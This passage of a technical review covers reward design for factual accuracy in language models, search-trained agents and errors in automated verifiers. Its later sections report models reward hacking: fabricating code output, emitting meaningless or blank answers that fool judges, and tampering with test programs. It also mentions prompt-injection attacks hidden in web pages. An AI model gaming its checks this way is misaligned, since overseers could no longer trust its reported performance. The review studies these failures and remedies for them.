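The study therefore shows that another team can't assume a published recipe will bring a similar gain when run with little compute on an 8-billion-parameter model. It also gives good reason to distrust precision reported without the number of claims, since the three-word biographies had the highest precision. It doesn't overturn the finding that checked claims can make a model more accurate, or the binary reward's results.

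A second team's results fall between the published gains and the failed reproductions. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each of the two online rewards and scored them with an F1 measure that counts precision and detail. Llama 3.1 8B improved by about 6.5 points with either reward, while the 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 models changed by between −0.9 and +1.7 points. The starting model mattered more than whether the reward gave partial credit or was all or nothing.

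### Confidence in single claims

Two methods from 2026 train a model to mark which parts of its own reasoning are reliable, rather than scoring only the finished answer. In one, Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning and labeled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer using only the reliable steps, and they trained the model to imitate the labeled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

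This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 score from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with about 68 for the two online rewards. The Qwen3 models gained 2.6 to 5.6 points. The labels affect what the model writes, since answers got shorter when the researchers changed some "reliable" labels to "unreliable" and longer when they did the opposite.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use numbers instead of two labels. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about the question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A user can set a threshold, and the final answer includes only the claims above it. The reward for accuracy is

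reward = Σ (z − 0.6)

where z is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. A right claim earns 0.4 points and a wrong one costs 0.6, so including a claim pays only if it is more than 60 percent likely to be right. Under this rule, the answer with two right claims earns 0.8 points and the one with 16 out of 20 earns 4.0. Because every additional true claim pays, padding would pay too. To prevent it, an answer gets −1 if an automatic check finds its claims irrelevant or unverifiable.

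Adding a reward for well-judged confidence to this formula made the model overconfident, with about 95 percent of its confidence scores ending up above 0.9. Liu and Wang subtracted the squared difference between each confidence and z, so a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.01 points if the claim is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. As training made more claims right, the model could give all of them high confidence and lose few points. If 84 percent of claims are right, giving every claim a confidence of 0.9 loses an average of only 0.14 points per claim.

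They solved this by first training confidence with DPO, using two versions of each answer that made the same claims with different confidences. In one version, the confidences had been corrected by checking the claims. They then trained with the accuracy reward, but excluded the tokens that expressed confidence from its updates.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 45.7 to 65.9 percent. The confidence stage produced most of the gain, raising the share from 49.2 to 64.7 percent, while the accuracy reward added only 1.2 points. The confidence scores remain a rough guide to whether a claim is correct. On FactBench, a set of difficult user questions, a correct claim received a higher score than a wrong one about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

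Liu and Wang's figures don't show that CURE is more accurate than the three-part reward. They report a large lead for CURE, but they took the three-part reward's score of 47.1 percent on biographies from Chen and colleagues' study, where the same untrained model had scored only 25.9 percent. Each method gained about 20 points over its own starting point.

All of these methods improve what a model writes from memory, but giving it access to documents can help much more. In Luo and colleagues' tests, training raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score on biographies from 39.9 to 49.7. The untrained model scored 84.4 when it could read retrieved documents while it wrote.

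## Outdated knowledge: feedback that teaches a model to search

Access to documents matters most when a fact has changed since training, because a model can reproduce its training text perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Feedback can't supply the new fact, but it can teach the model to look it up.

### Why ratings can't keep facts current

An outdated answer was once right, unlike an invented article or a wrong product such as 1,766 for 37 times 48. A rater who approved "Joe Biden" as the name of the US president in June 2024 was correct, but if developers reuse that rating in 2026, they reward a wrong answer. If a tenth of the answers in a dataset change each year, about a fifth of its ratings are wrong after two years.

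New ratings would correct the labels but wouldn't give the model the name of a town's new mayor. Developers could finetune the model on that name, but Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly this way and may hallucinate more afterwards.

Two other methods change what the weights contain. Continued pretraining runs the original next-token training on newer text, which moves the knowledge cutoff later, but developers have to repeat it as the world changes. Editing methods, such as ROME from 2022, alter a small part of the network so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. These edits often fail to carry over to related facts, so a model may name the new mayor but still give the old mayor's party.

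A model that can search can look up facts instead of storing them in its weights. When a mayor leaves office, someone updates a web page, and the model doesn't need retraining. It only has to learn when an answer may have changed, how to search for it, and when to rely on a new page over its memory. It also needs today's date, which developers can put in the prompt.

### Learning to search from the final answer

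Early systems searched because a prompt told them to, as ReAct did, or because they had imitated examples, as Toolformer did. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that such methods often need high-quality demonstrations, which are hard to produce in large numbers. Two projects from March 2025 did without them. *ReSearch* (2025) used GRPO with no example reasoning to imitate, and Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, rewarded only the final answer. Search-R1 works as follows:

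1. The prompt tells the model to reason first, to search whenever it lacks some knowledge, and to put its queries and its final answer between markers.
2. The model writes until it completes a query or an answer.
3. After a query, a program runs the search and inserts the results into the text. The model reasons about them, then searches again or answers.
4. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink.
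5. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches the maximum number of actions.
6. Another program compares the answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.
7. PPO or GRPO updates the weights, using only the tokens that the model wrote.

Leaving out the retrieved text makes training more stable, but it also means the model's knowledge is about as old after training as before.

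The model gets no reward for searching itself, but rewarding correct answers can make it search more often, just as rewarding correct sums can teach a model to write out steps. Suppose the policy tries eight times to name a mayor who took office after its training cutoff. It searches in three attempts and finds the name in two of them. In the other five it relies on memory and is wrong every time. The update then makes searching more likely.

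On seven question sets, Search-R1 with Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent higher than methods that retrieve documents without this training, and with Qwen2.5-3B it scored 20 percent higher. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

They don't show that the model learned to prefer newer facts. Two later studies that build on Search-R1, described below, have the model search a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which makes experiments repeatable and suits old answer keys. If the model searched today's web, it might find that an answer had changed, and the old key would mark the current answer wrong. Training a model to prefer newer facts therefore requires answer keys that developers keep up to date.

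### Paying for the search itself

Rewarding the final answer doesn't teach a model to search when it always answers correctly from memory, because attempts that are all correct give no training signal. If the model can often guess what the grader wants, it may stop searching altogether.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, saw this happen while training a customer support agent for a company's referral program. The agent, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, could look up customer records and search a knowledge base of program rules. An early reward used the F1 formula to combine precision (the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved evidence supported) and coverage (the share of a human operator's verified claims that the answer included). This reward gave no credit for consulting the rules. The agent almost stopped using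 the knowledge base and answered from memorized patterns, which would go out of date as soon as the company changed a deadline or a bonus.

The researchers then added a retrieval bonus:

reward = F1(p, c) + 0.2 · p · q, capped at 1

where q is the share of the relevant sections of the knowledge base that the agent retrieved. Multiplying by p reduces the bonus if the agent finds the right section but then makes unsupported claims. With the bonus, the share of text answers containing a hallucination fell from 32.5 to 26.7 percent. The agent also replied in text to only 70 percent of requests, down from 81 percent, and handled the rest by asking a question or passing the customer on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from attempting fewer answers.

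Doubling the weight to 0.4 brought hallucinations back up to 30.7 percent, slightly below the rate without a bonus. The cap on the reward may explain the increase. Suppose the agent retrieves every relevant section and writes an answer with a precision of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.69. With a weight of 0.2 the reward is 0.85, so the agent can still raise it by removing unsupported claims. With a weight of 0.4 the reward is already 1, so removing the fifth of the claims that have no support would not raise it.

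The final reward also included penalties for breaking the company's rules and a greater weight on precision, which helped more than the retrieval bonus. The final agent hallucinated in 8.6 percent of its text answers. Replacing its search results with exactly the right passages made almost no difference (8.3 against 8.2 percent), so poor search was no longer the main cause of the remaining errors. In a live test, 80.8 percent of the agent's conversations were closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3 percent for the company's older scripted bot.

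A much larger payment for searching appears in the reward used by Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, a study of training algorithms:

| Answer | Without a search | After one search | After three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, in the right format | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

This reward can favor searching even when searching makes answers less accurate. Suppose a model would always answer correctly from memory, which earns 1.1. If searching lowers its accuracy to 70 percent, one search earns an average of 0.7 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.16, which is more than it earns from memory. Hu, Zhou and colleagues used the same reward for every algorithm they compared, so their results don't show whether rewarding searches improved accuracy.

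### Searching without need

Unnecessary searches waste time and money, and irrelevant results can mislead the model. A reward for correctness alone doesn't discourage unnecessary searches, because a model that searches but then answers correctly from memory gets the same reward as one that needed the results.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, reward correct answers differently depending on what the model already knows. They estimate two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, b, is how likely the model is to answer the question correctly without searching. The second, d, is how likely its answer is to change if the retrieved passages disappear. A correct answer then earns

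from memory: 1 + α · b

after searching: 1 + λ · d · (1 − b) − η · (1 if it searched more than once, otherwise 0)

The researchers test what the model knows by disabling search and asking it the question. They test whether it used the evidence by deleting the retrieved passages just before the final answer and letting it answer again. Running both tests on every training answer would be slow, so they train two small classifiers to predict the results from the model's internal activations. They retrain the classifiers regularly because the model changes during training.

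The table compares this reward with simpler ones for a correct answer. For Search-G1, it assumes α and λ are both 0.5 and d is 0.8.

| Reward | From memory | After one search |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 |
| Large payment for searching | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Search-G1, model probably knows the answer (b = 0.9) | 1.45 | 1.04 |
| Search-G1, model probably doesn't (b = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.36 |

Cheng and colleagues report that their models had competitive accuracy on four sets of questions, searched less than other search-trained models and relied more on the evidence they found.

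This reward has a serious weakness for outdated knowledge because it measures what the model knows against a fixed answer key. If the model's remembered answer is the mayor of 2018 and the key also dates from 2018, b will be high, and training will discourage the search that would have found the current mayor. A reward against needless searching should therefore treat questions about current officeholders, prices or laws differently from questions about birthplaces, even if the model's answers always match the key.

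### How much search helps

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, its main reasoning model of August 2025, answered 55 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly without web access. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 95.1 percent with web search. About 3 percent of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

Better training also reduced errors, whether or not the model could search. On three tests of long answers, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its predecessor, o3, both with browsing on and with it off. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so these rates don't describe its current ones.

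Search also reduces the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for two sets of questions, one answered from memory and one with web search allowed. From memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent, GPT-5 55.8 and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6, a gap of 46 points between the best and worst. On the search questions, they scored 83.8, 77.7 and 73.2 percent, a gap of 11 points. Because the questions differed, the change in each model's score doesn't measure what search adds.

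HalluHard is a much harder test. It starts conversations with 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions in each. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge reads the source in full. The table shows the percentage of claims that were hallucinations or, for programming, the percentage of responses that contained one.

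| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| **Average** | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate, but with search Claude did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law.

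For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated wrong references, such as a paper that doesn't exist, from claims that the cited paper doesn't support.

| Model | Wrong references, without → with search | Unsupported claims, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong references for both models. It removed about two-thirds of Claude's unsupported claims but only 30 percent of GPT-5.2's. A search result is often enough to confirm that a paper exists, but checking the paper's findings may require the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

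None of these results measures outdated knowledge directly. SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers shouldn't change. HalluHard's research and medical questions come from documents that were public by 2023, so that the models could have seen them in training. Fan and colleagues treat outdated training data as a separate problem from hallucination. The tests show that search fills gaps in a model's knowledge, but a model with outdated knowledge also has an old answer that competes with the new one.

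FreshQA, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, tests this case. Its 600 questions include some with answers that never change, some with answers that change over several years, some with answers that change within a year, and some that contain a false premise. The researchers update the answer key, so an unchanged model can get a question right one year and wrong the next. A good test of search training would compare a model's scores on the questions with fast-changing answers before and after training, using the same search engine both times.

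### When the sources are wrong or out of date

A model that has learned to trust search results can also repeat their mistakes. Old pages are a particular problem for facts that change. A former mayor who served for ten years may appear in thousands of articles, and the successor in only a few. A model asked who the mayor is will answer wrongly if it picks the name that appears on the most pages. The date of a page helps, but a new article can repeat an old figure, and a page from last year may still be right.

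Developers could train a model to handle such conflicts by giving it dated pages that disagree, asking what was true on a particular day, and rewarding the correct answer. Reversing the dates in some examples would stop the model from learning to always choose the newest page.

Company documents also go out of date or leave things out. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims by human support operators against the knowledge base and customer records. About a quarter lacked full support. Roughly 580 of these concerned general rules missing from the documents, such as how long a status update takes, and others depended on customer records that the agent couldn't see. Training the agent to imitate the operators would have taught it to make such claims without evidence. The researchers instead had editors add missing rules to the knowledge base, and rewarded the agent only for covering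 claims that its sources supported.

If the sources don't settle a question, the model should say so. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward for "I don't know" on how well the model answers the same question in its other attempts. Suppose that, of eight attempts with the same documents, one is right, six are wrong and one abstains. The method estimates a 96 percent chance that the model's accuracy on this question is below one half, and the abstention earns +0.46. If six were right and one wrong, it would earn −0.46. On three sets of questions, this gave more precise answers than strong competing methods. But the method judges correctness against a reference answer, so if that answer and the documents are both out of date, it rewards the old answer.

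A search tool can also fail completely. OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes during training, and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. In tests with broken browsing tools, 11 percent of its responses were deceptive, compared with 61 percent for o3. Deceptive responses included, for example, those with made-up information.

Some web pages contain hidden instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of such attacks in an automated test, up from 96.23 percent. The test doesn't cover pages that only contain false information, such as the wrong name for a city's mayor.

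## How often automated evaluators err, and what training does with the errors

The program that scores a model's answers can be wrong even when its sources are right. If it accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), training makes the model more likely to give that answer. If it rejects a right answer (a false negative), training makes the model less likely to give it.

### Checkers for mathematics and code

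Rule-based checkers use fixed rules for numbers and notation to decide whether a final answer matches the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on a model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. About 99 percent or more of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86 to 93 percent of the correct answers. One correct answer, 45°, was rejected because the reference answer was written as π/4.

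Recall dropped to between 35 and 58 percent on a general science dataset, where answers take more varied forms. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because the rules often fail on the complex problems that only those models can solve.

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs, because they can't cover every input. Gupta and Joshi, whose October 2026 survey covers 58 studies of verifier errors, report that the original tests for MBPP accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set also rejects some correct programs. For 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks in a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

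A language model used as a verifier can recognize that 45° equals π/4, but it is easier to fool than a rule checker. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared a rule checker with an LLM verifier on one model's answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. The rule checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The LLM verifier rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

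| Evaluator | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checkers, mathematics | About 1% of accepted answers or fewer | 7–14% of right answers | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule checkers, general science | 0–2% of accepted answers | 42–65% of right answers | Huang and colleagues |
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0% of all answers | 10.4% of all answers | Cai and colleagues |
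| LLM verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% of all answers | 16.2% of all answers | Cai and colleagues |
| Unit tests, MBPP | 15.3% of programs that a larger set of tests rejected | – | Gupta and Joshi |

The rows use different denominators, so most of them are not directly comparable.

The direction of the errors also depends on who built the checker and how they set it up. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In another study, language models wrote unit tests to replace weak ones, and 61.9 percent of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. One reward model for mathematics accepted 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39 percent of right ones.

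The reference can be wrong too. According to the survey, faulty references affect 11 percent of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The formal statements given to proof checkers can also be faulty. An audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks reported 4,833 flaws, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

### Fact-checkers and the people who check them

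No complete answer key exists for the claims in a biography, so researchers usually compare automated fact-checkers' verdicts with people's. SAFE's developers reported in 2024 that it agreed with human raters on about 72 percent of claims. OpenAI tested the web-connected model it used to grade GPT-5's factual claims and found 75 percent agreement. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore in October 2026 and found that it matched the consensus of two annotators on 84 percent of claims.

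| Fact-checker | Agreement with people | What else the test found |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | About 72% | SAFE was right in about 76% of a sample of disagreements |
| OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 | 75% | The grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did |
| VeriScore | 84% | The two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of claims |

None of these percentages is the fact-checker's accuracy, because people make mistakes too. Suppose a fact-checker is right with probability a, a person is right with probability h, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each claim is either true or false, they agree with probability

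a · h + (1 − a) · (1 − h)

If the fact-checker agrees with people 75 percent of the time, its accuracy then depends on how often people are right. The fact-checker is right 75 percent of the time if people are always right, 86 percent if people are right 85 percent of the time, and 100 percent if people are right 75 percent of the time.

If a fact-checker and a person both miss the most plausible false claims, their agreement makes the fact-checker look more accurate than it is. Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading LLM judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors were correlated.

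SAFE and the raters disagreed on about 28 percent of claims, and SAFE was right in roughly three-quarters of a sample of these disagreements. If every verdict they agreed on was correct, SAFE's accuracy was about 93 percent and the raters' was at most 79 percent. Shared mistakes would lower both figures. OpenAI also inspected disagreements and found in its grader's favor, but such a check is convincing only if the reviewers are more careful than the original raters and aren't biased toward the grader's verdict.

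In the VeriScore audit, two of the researchers labeled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore had accepted half of the claims. The two researchers agreed on 78 percent of them. If they were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, the formula above implies that each was right about 87 percent of the time. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected.

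VeriScore therefore makes models look less accurate than they are. It accepted about 35 percent of the claims in biographies by the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. If the audit's rates apply to those biographies, the share of claims that were actually supported was 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 57 percent. This estimate is rough because the audit pooled claims from six versions of the model.

The choice of evidence can matter more than the fact-checker's own mistakes. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, roughly twice the gap between the best and worst training methods in their main comparison, and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Splitting the text into claims is also unreliable,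 since two runs on the same response produced identical lists less than half the time.

### What random errors do to training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed how GRPO responds to random errors. In their model, every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, and every right answer has the same chance of rejection. With rewards of 1 and 0, a right answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference is

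J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ. The earlier example of 37 × 48, with three right answers out of eight, shows how one mistake weakens the signal:

| Checker | J | σ | Gap in average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1 | 0.48 | 2.07 |
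| Rejects one of the three right answers | 0.67 | 0.43 | 1.54 |
| Accepts one of the five wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.60 |

If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, then in Rad and colleagues' model p changes at the rate

−η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Training makes wrong answers rarer when J is positive, favors neither right nor wrong answers when J is zero, and makes wrong answers dominate when J is negative. Any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker if training is unlimited, has no KL penalty and starts from a model that gives at least some right answers.

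The delay can still be long. Late in training, p falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, if the checker never rejects a right answer. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, p falls in proportion to 1/t, so reducing the remaining errors to a quarter takes four times as many steps instead of twice as many.

J is easy to miscalculate from published error rates. It depends on the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted and the share of right answers that it rejected, but Cai and colleagues report errors as percentages of all 500 answers. Putting those percentages straight into the formula gives 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the LLM verifier. The rule checker's J would be 0.90 only if all 500 answers were right, and it is lower otherwise.

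For the LLM verifier, the difference is much larger. If 300 of the answers were wrong and 200 were right, its false-positive rate was 168/300, or 56 percent, and its false-negative rate was 81/200, or 40.5 percent. J is then 0.035, and it stays at or below 0.04 for any other split, so the verifier's verdicts on these answers were at best slightly more informative than a coin toss.

Cai and colleagues also trained four models with either a rule checker or an LLM judge. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

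| Model | Before training | Rule checker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |

The rule checker worked better every time, despite its rejections. The three models that improved with the LLM judge are all Qwen models, and some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, so the judge's verdicts may have contributed little to the improvement.

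Experiments with artificial errors broadly support the analysis. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and found that accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared to 75.9 percent with correct rewards.

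J doesn't fully predict how training turns out, though. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30 percent of questions, although J was still 0.4. The kind of error also matters in runs of limited length. With J at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model ended at 16.0 percent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives. It reached 20.8 percent with no errors.

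With a KL penalty, evaluator errors can permanently lower accuracy instead of only slowing learning. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a perfect checker multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), while a noisy one multiplies them by only exp(J/β). If the reference model is right half the time and β is 0.5, accuracy ends at 88 percent with a perfect checker and 73 percent with J at 0.5. With β at 0.001, which Cai and colleagues used, the difference practically disappears. GRPO's division by σ changes the exact numbers, but Rad and colleagues also find that a KL penalty makes the final accuracy depend on J.

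### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In practice, evaluators' errors are usually systematic. A checker that rejects one number format does so every time, and a judge that gives higher scores to a certain style does so even when the answer is wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker for decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a method similar to GRPO.

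| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes, at rates of 20 or 50% | Slower, with similar final accuracy in most runs |
| Rejecting right answers in one common format | Slower, as the model first had to drop the format |
| Accepting answers close to the right one | Plateau below the accuracy that a perfect checker gives |
| Accepting anything that contains a certain polite word | Plateau |
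| Accepting anything that names a certain programming language | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 and 0.6 percent in the last two cases, compared with 85.6 percent with a perfect checker.

The two words had such different effects because the models learned a way of answering along with each word. With the polite word, a model put the word at the beginning and then worked through the sum as before. Once every answer contained the word, every answer earned the same reward and the learning stopped. With the name of the programming language, a model began to write code that it couldn't run and then made up the output.

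A simplified example shows why the second habit spread. Suppose working step by step gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. Writing code and inventing its output is almost never right, but it gets a reward of 1 every time because the checker accepts the word. Training therefore favors writing code, and the model gradually stops doing the arithmetic.

J does not predict this. The planted checker never rejected a right answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not be negative. If only 1 percent of wrong answers contain the word at first, J starts at 0.99, and it falls to 0 when all of them contain it. The formula compares right answers with wrong ones on average, but training can also favor some ways of answering over others.

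The initial error rate was also a poor guide to how training would turn out. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker whose errors fell mostly on one side of the true value could cause collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. The outcome depended more on how often the model produced the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained from it. In one case mentioned by Gupta and Joshi, the checker accepted the trigger only half the time, and the model never learned to exploit it.

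### Exploits of real judges and tests

Researchers have seen the same pattern without planting any errors. Huang and colleagues finetuned a small language model to judge whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. Finetuning raised the judge's recall from 49 to 62 percent and its precision from 68 to 73 percent on answers that a rule checker had rejected. They then used the finetuned judge to train Qwen2.5-7B.

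After about 450 steps of training with the finetuned judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model fell. The model had learned to produce meaningless responses that passed as correct. Its accuracy on mathematics tests eventually collapsed, and even its best checkpoint scored 55.6 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for a model trained with the original, less accurate judge. On science questions, the model trained with the finetuned judge scored 35.9 percent, slightly lower than before training.

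The original version of the judge was also easy to fool in direct tests, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect the model wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a judge that works well with one model may fail with a stronger one.

In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94 percent of a model's outputs became the same empty phrase because the judge accepted it. In a third, training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics, mostly because the judge accepted blank answers. Larger judges tend to be harder to fool, but they can still be fooled.

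Models can also tamper with the program that tests them, if they have access to it. In one experiment, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini ended up cheating this way in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solved only 1.2 percent of the programming problems. In another, six models first imitated example solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two of the six learned to cheat during the reinforcement learning that followed, and their real performance collapsed.

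Faulty tests are not always exploitable, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied three model families trained on MBPP's original unit tests. Close to half of the reward for programs that should have failed went to programs with real bugs, but such programs did not become more common. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on separate problems. A test that misses a particular input doesn't necessarily give a model a trick it can reuse on other problems.

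No comparable experiment has isolated the errors of fact-checkers, but some of these errors look systematic. For example, a fact-checker that finds no evidence for true claims about obscure people penalizes such claims every time. A model can respond by writing less about these people, which is partly desirable because its claims about them are also more likely to be wrong. A fact-checker that gives credit for true but irrelevant statements is easier to exploit, because a model can add them to almost any answer.

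### Rules first, then a model

A common remedy is to let a rule checker decide first and ask a language model about the answers it rejects. This keeps the rule checker's reliable acceptances and recovers some of the correct answers it wrongly rejected. When Huang and colleagues combined a rule checker with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3 percent, and training took 25.7 percent longer. Gupta and Joshi report that another small verifier, TinyV, brought gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6 percent to the time per step. Its developers did not report how often it accepts wrong answers.

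Running the rule checker before the language model doesn't prevent exploitation, because a meaningless answer that the rule checker rejects then goes to the language model, which may accept it. The collapse described above happened in this arrangement.

A verifier that gives its verdict immediately seems safer than one that reasons in text first, because a misleading answer can influence the reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested several verifiers with manipulated answers. Six representative kinds of manipulation fooled their own finetuned judge 11 to 35 percent of the time, but fooled xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict directly, at most 1.1 percent of the time. When they trained a model with xVerify-3B as the second check, the model's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

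Another approach is to train the judge on the strings that fool it. In ten training runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false positives from 655 to 42. It prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

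If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust the reward without changing the verifier. Cai and colleagues' first method replaces the observed reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J

With a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The reward for a right answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and the reward for a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as with a perfect checker.

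The correction becomes unstable when J is small. With error rates of 40 and 50 percent, J is 0.1, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 6 and a rejected one gets −4, and chance has a large effect on each update. GRPO's usual reward normalization would cancel the correction, so Cai and colleagues skip it.

The second method requires only the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers the evaluator rejects. If that rate is 20 percent, the method gives each accepted answer a weight of +0.2 and each rejected answer a weight of −0.8. The average weight of right answers is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the evaluator accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, their average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to right answers.

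To estimate the false-negative rate during training, the researchers sent a tenth of the rule checker's rejections to TinyV. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way took 8,255 extra checks. Across the four models, the second method, which uses this estimate to correct the gradient, scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher on average than the rule checker alone. Rechecking the rejections without correcting the gradient lowered the average score of three of the four models, so the extra checks alone can't explain the improvement.

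The gains were larger with artificial errors. In one test, 20 percent of wrong answers were marked correct, and either 5 or 45 percent of correct answers were marked wrong, depending on the format. Ordinary training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, but the second method raised it to 31.9. The correction can also protect other skills. Noisy rewards reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9 percent, but with the second method it was 74.2.

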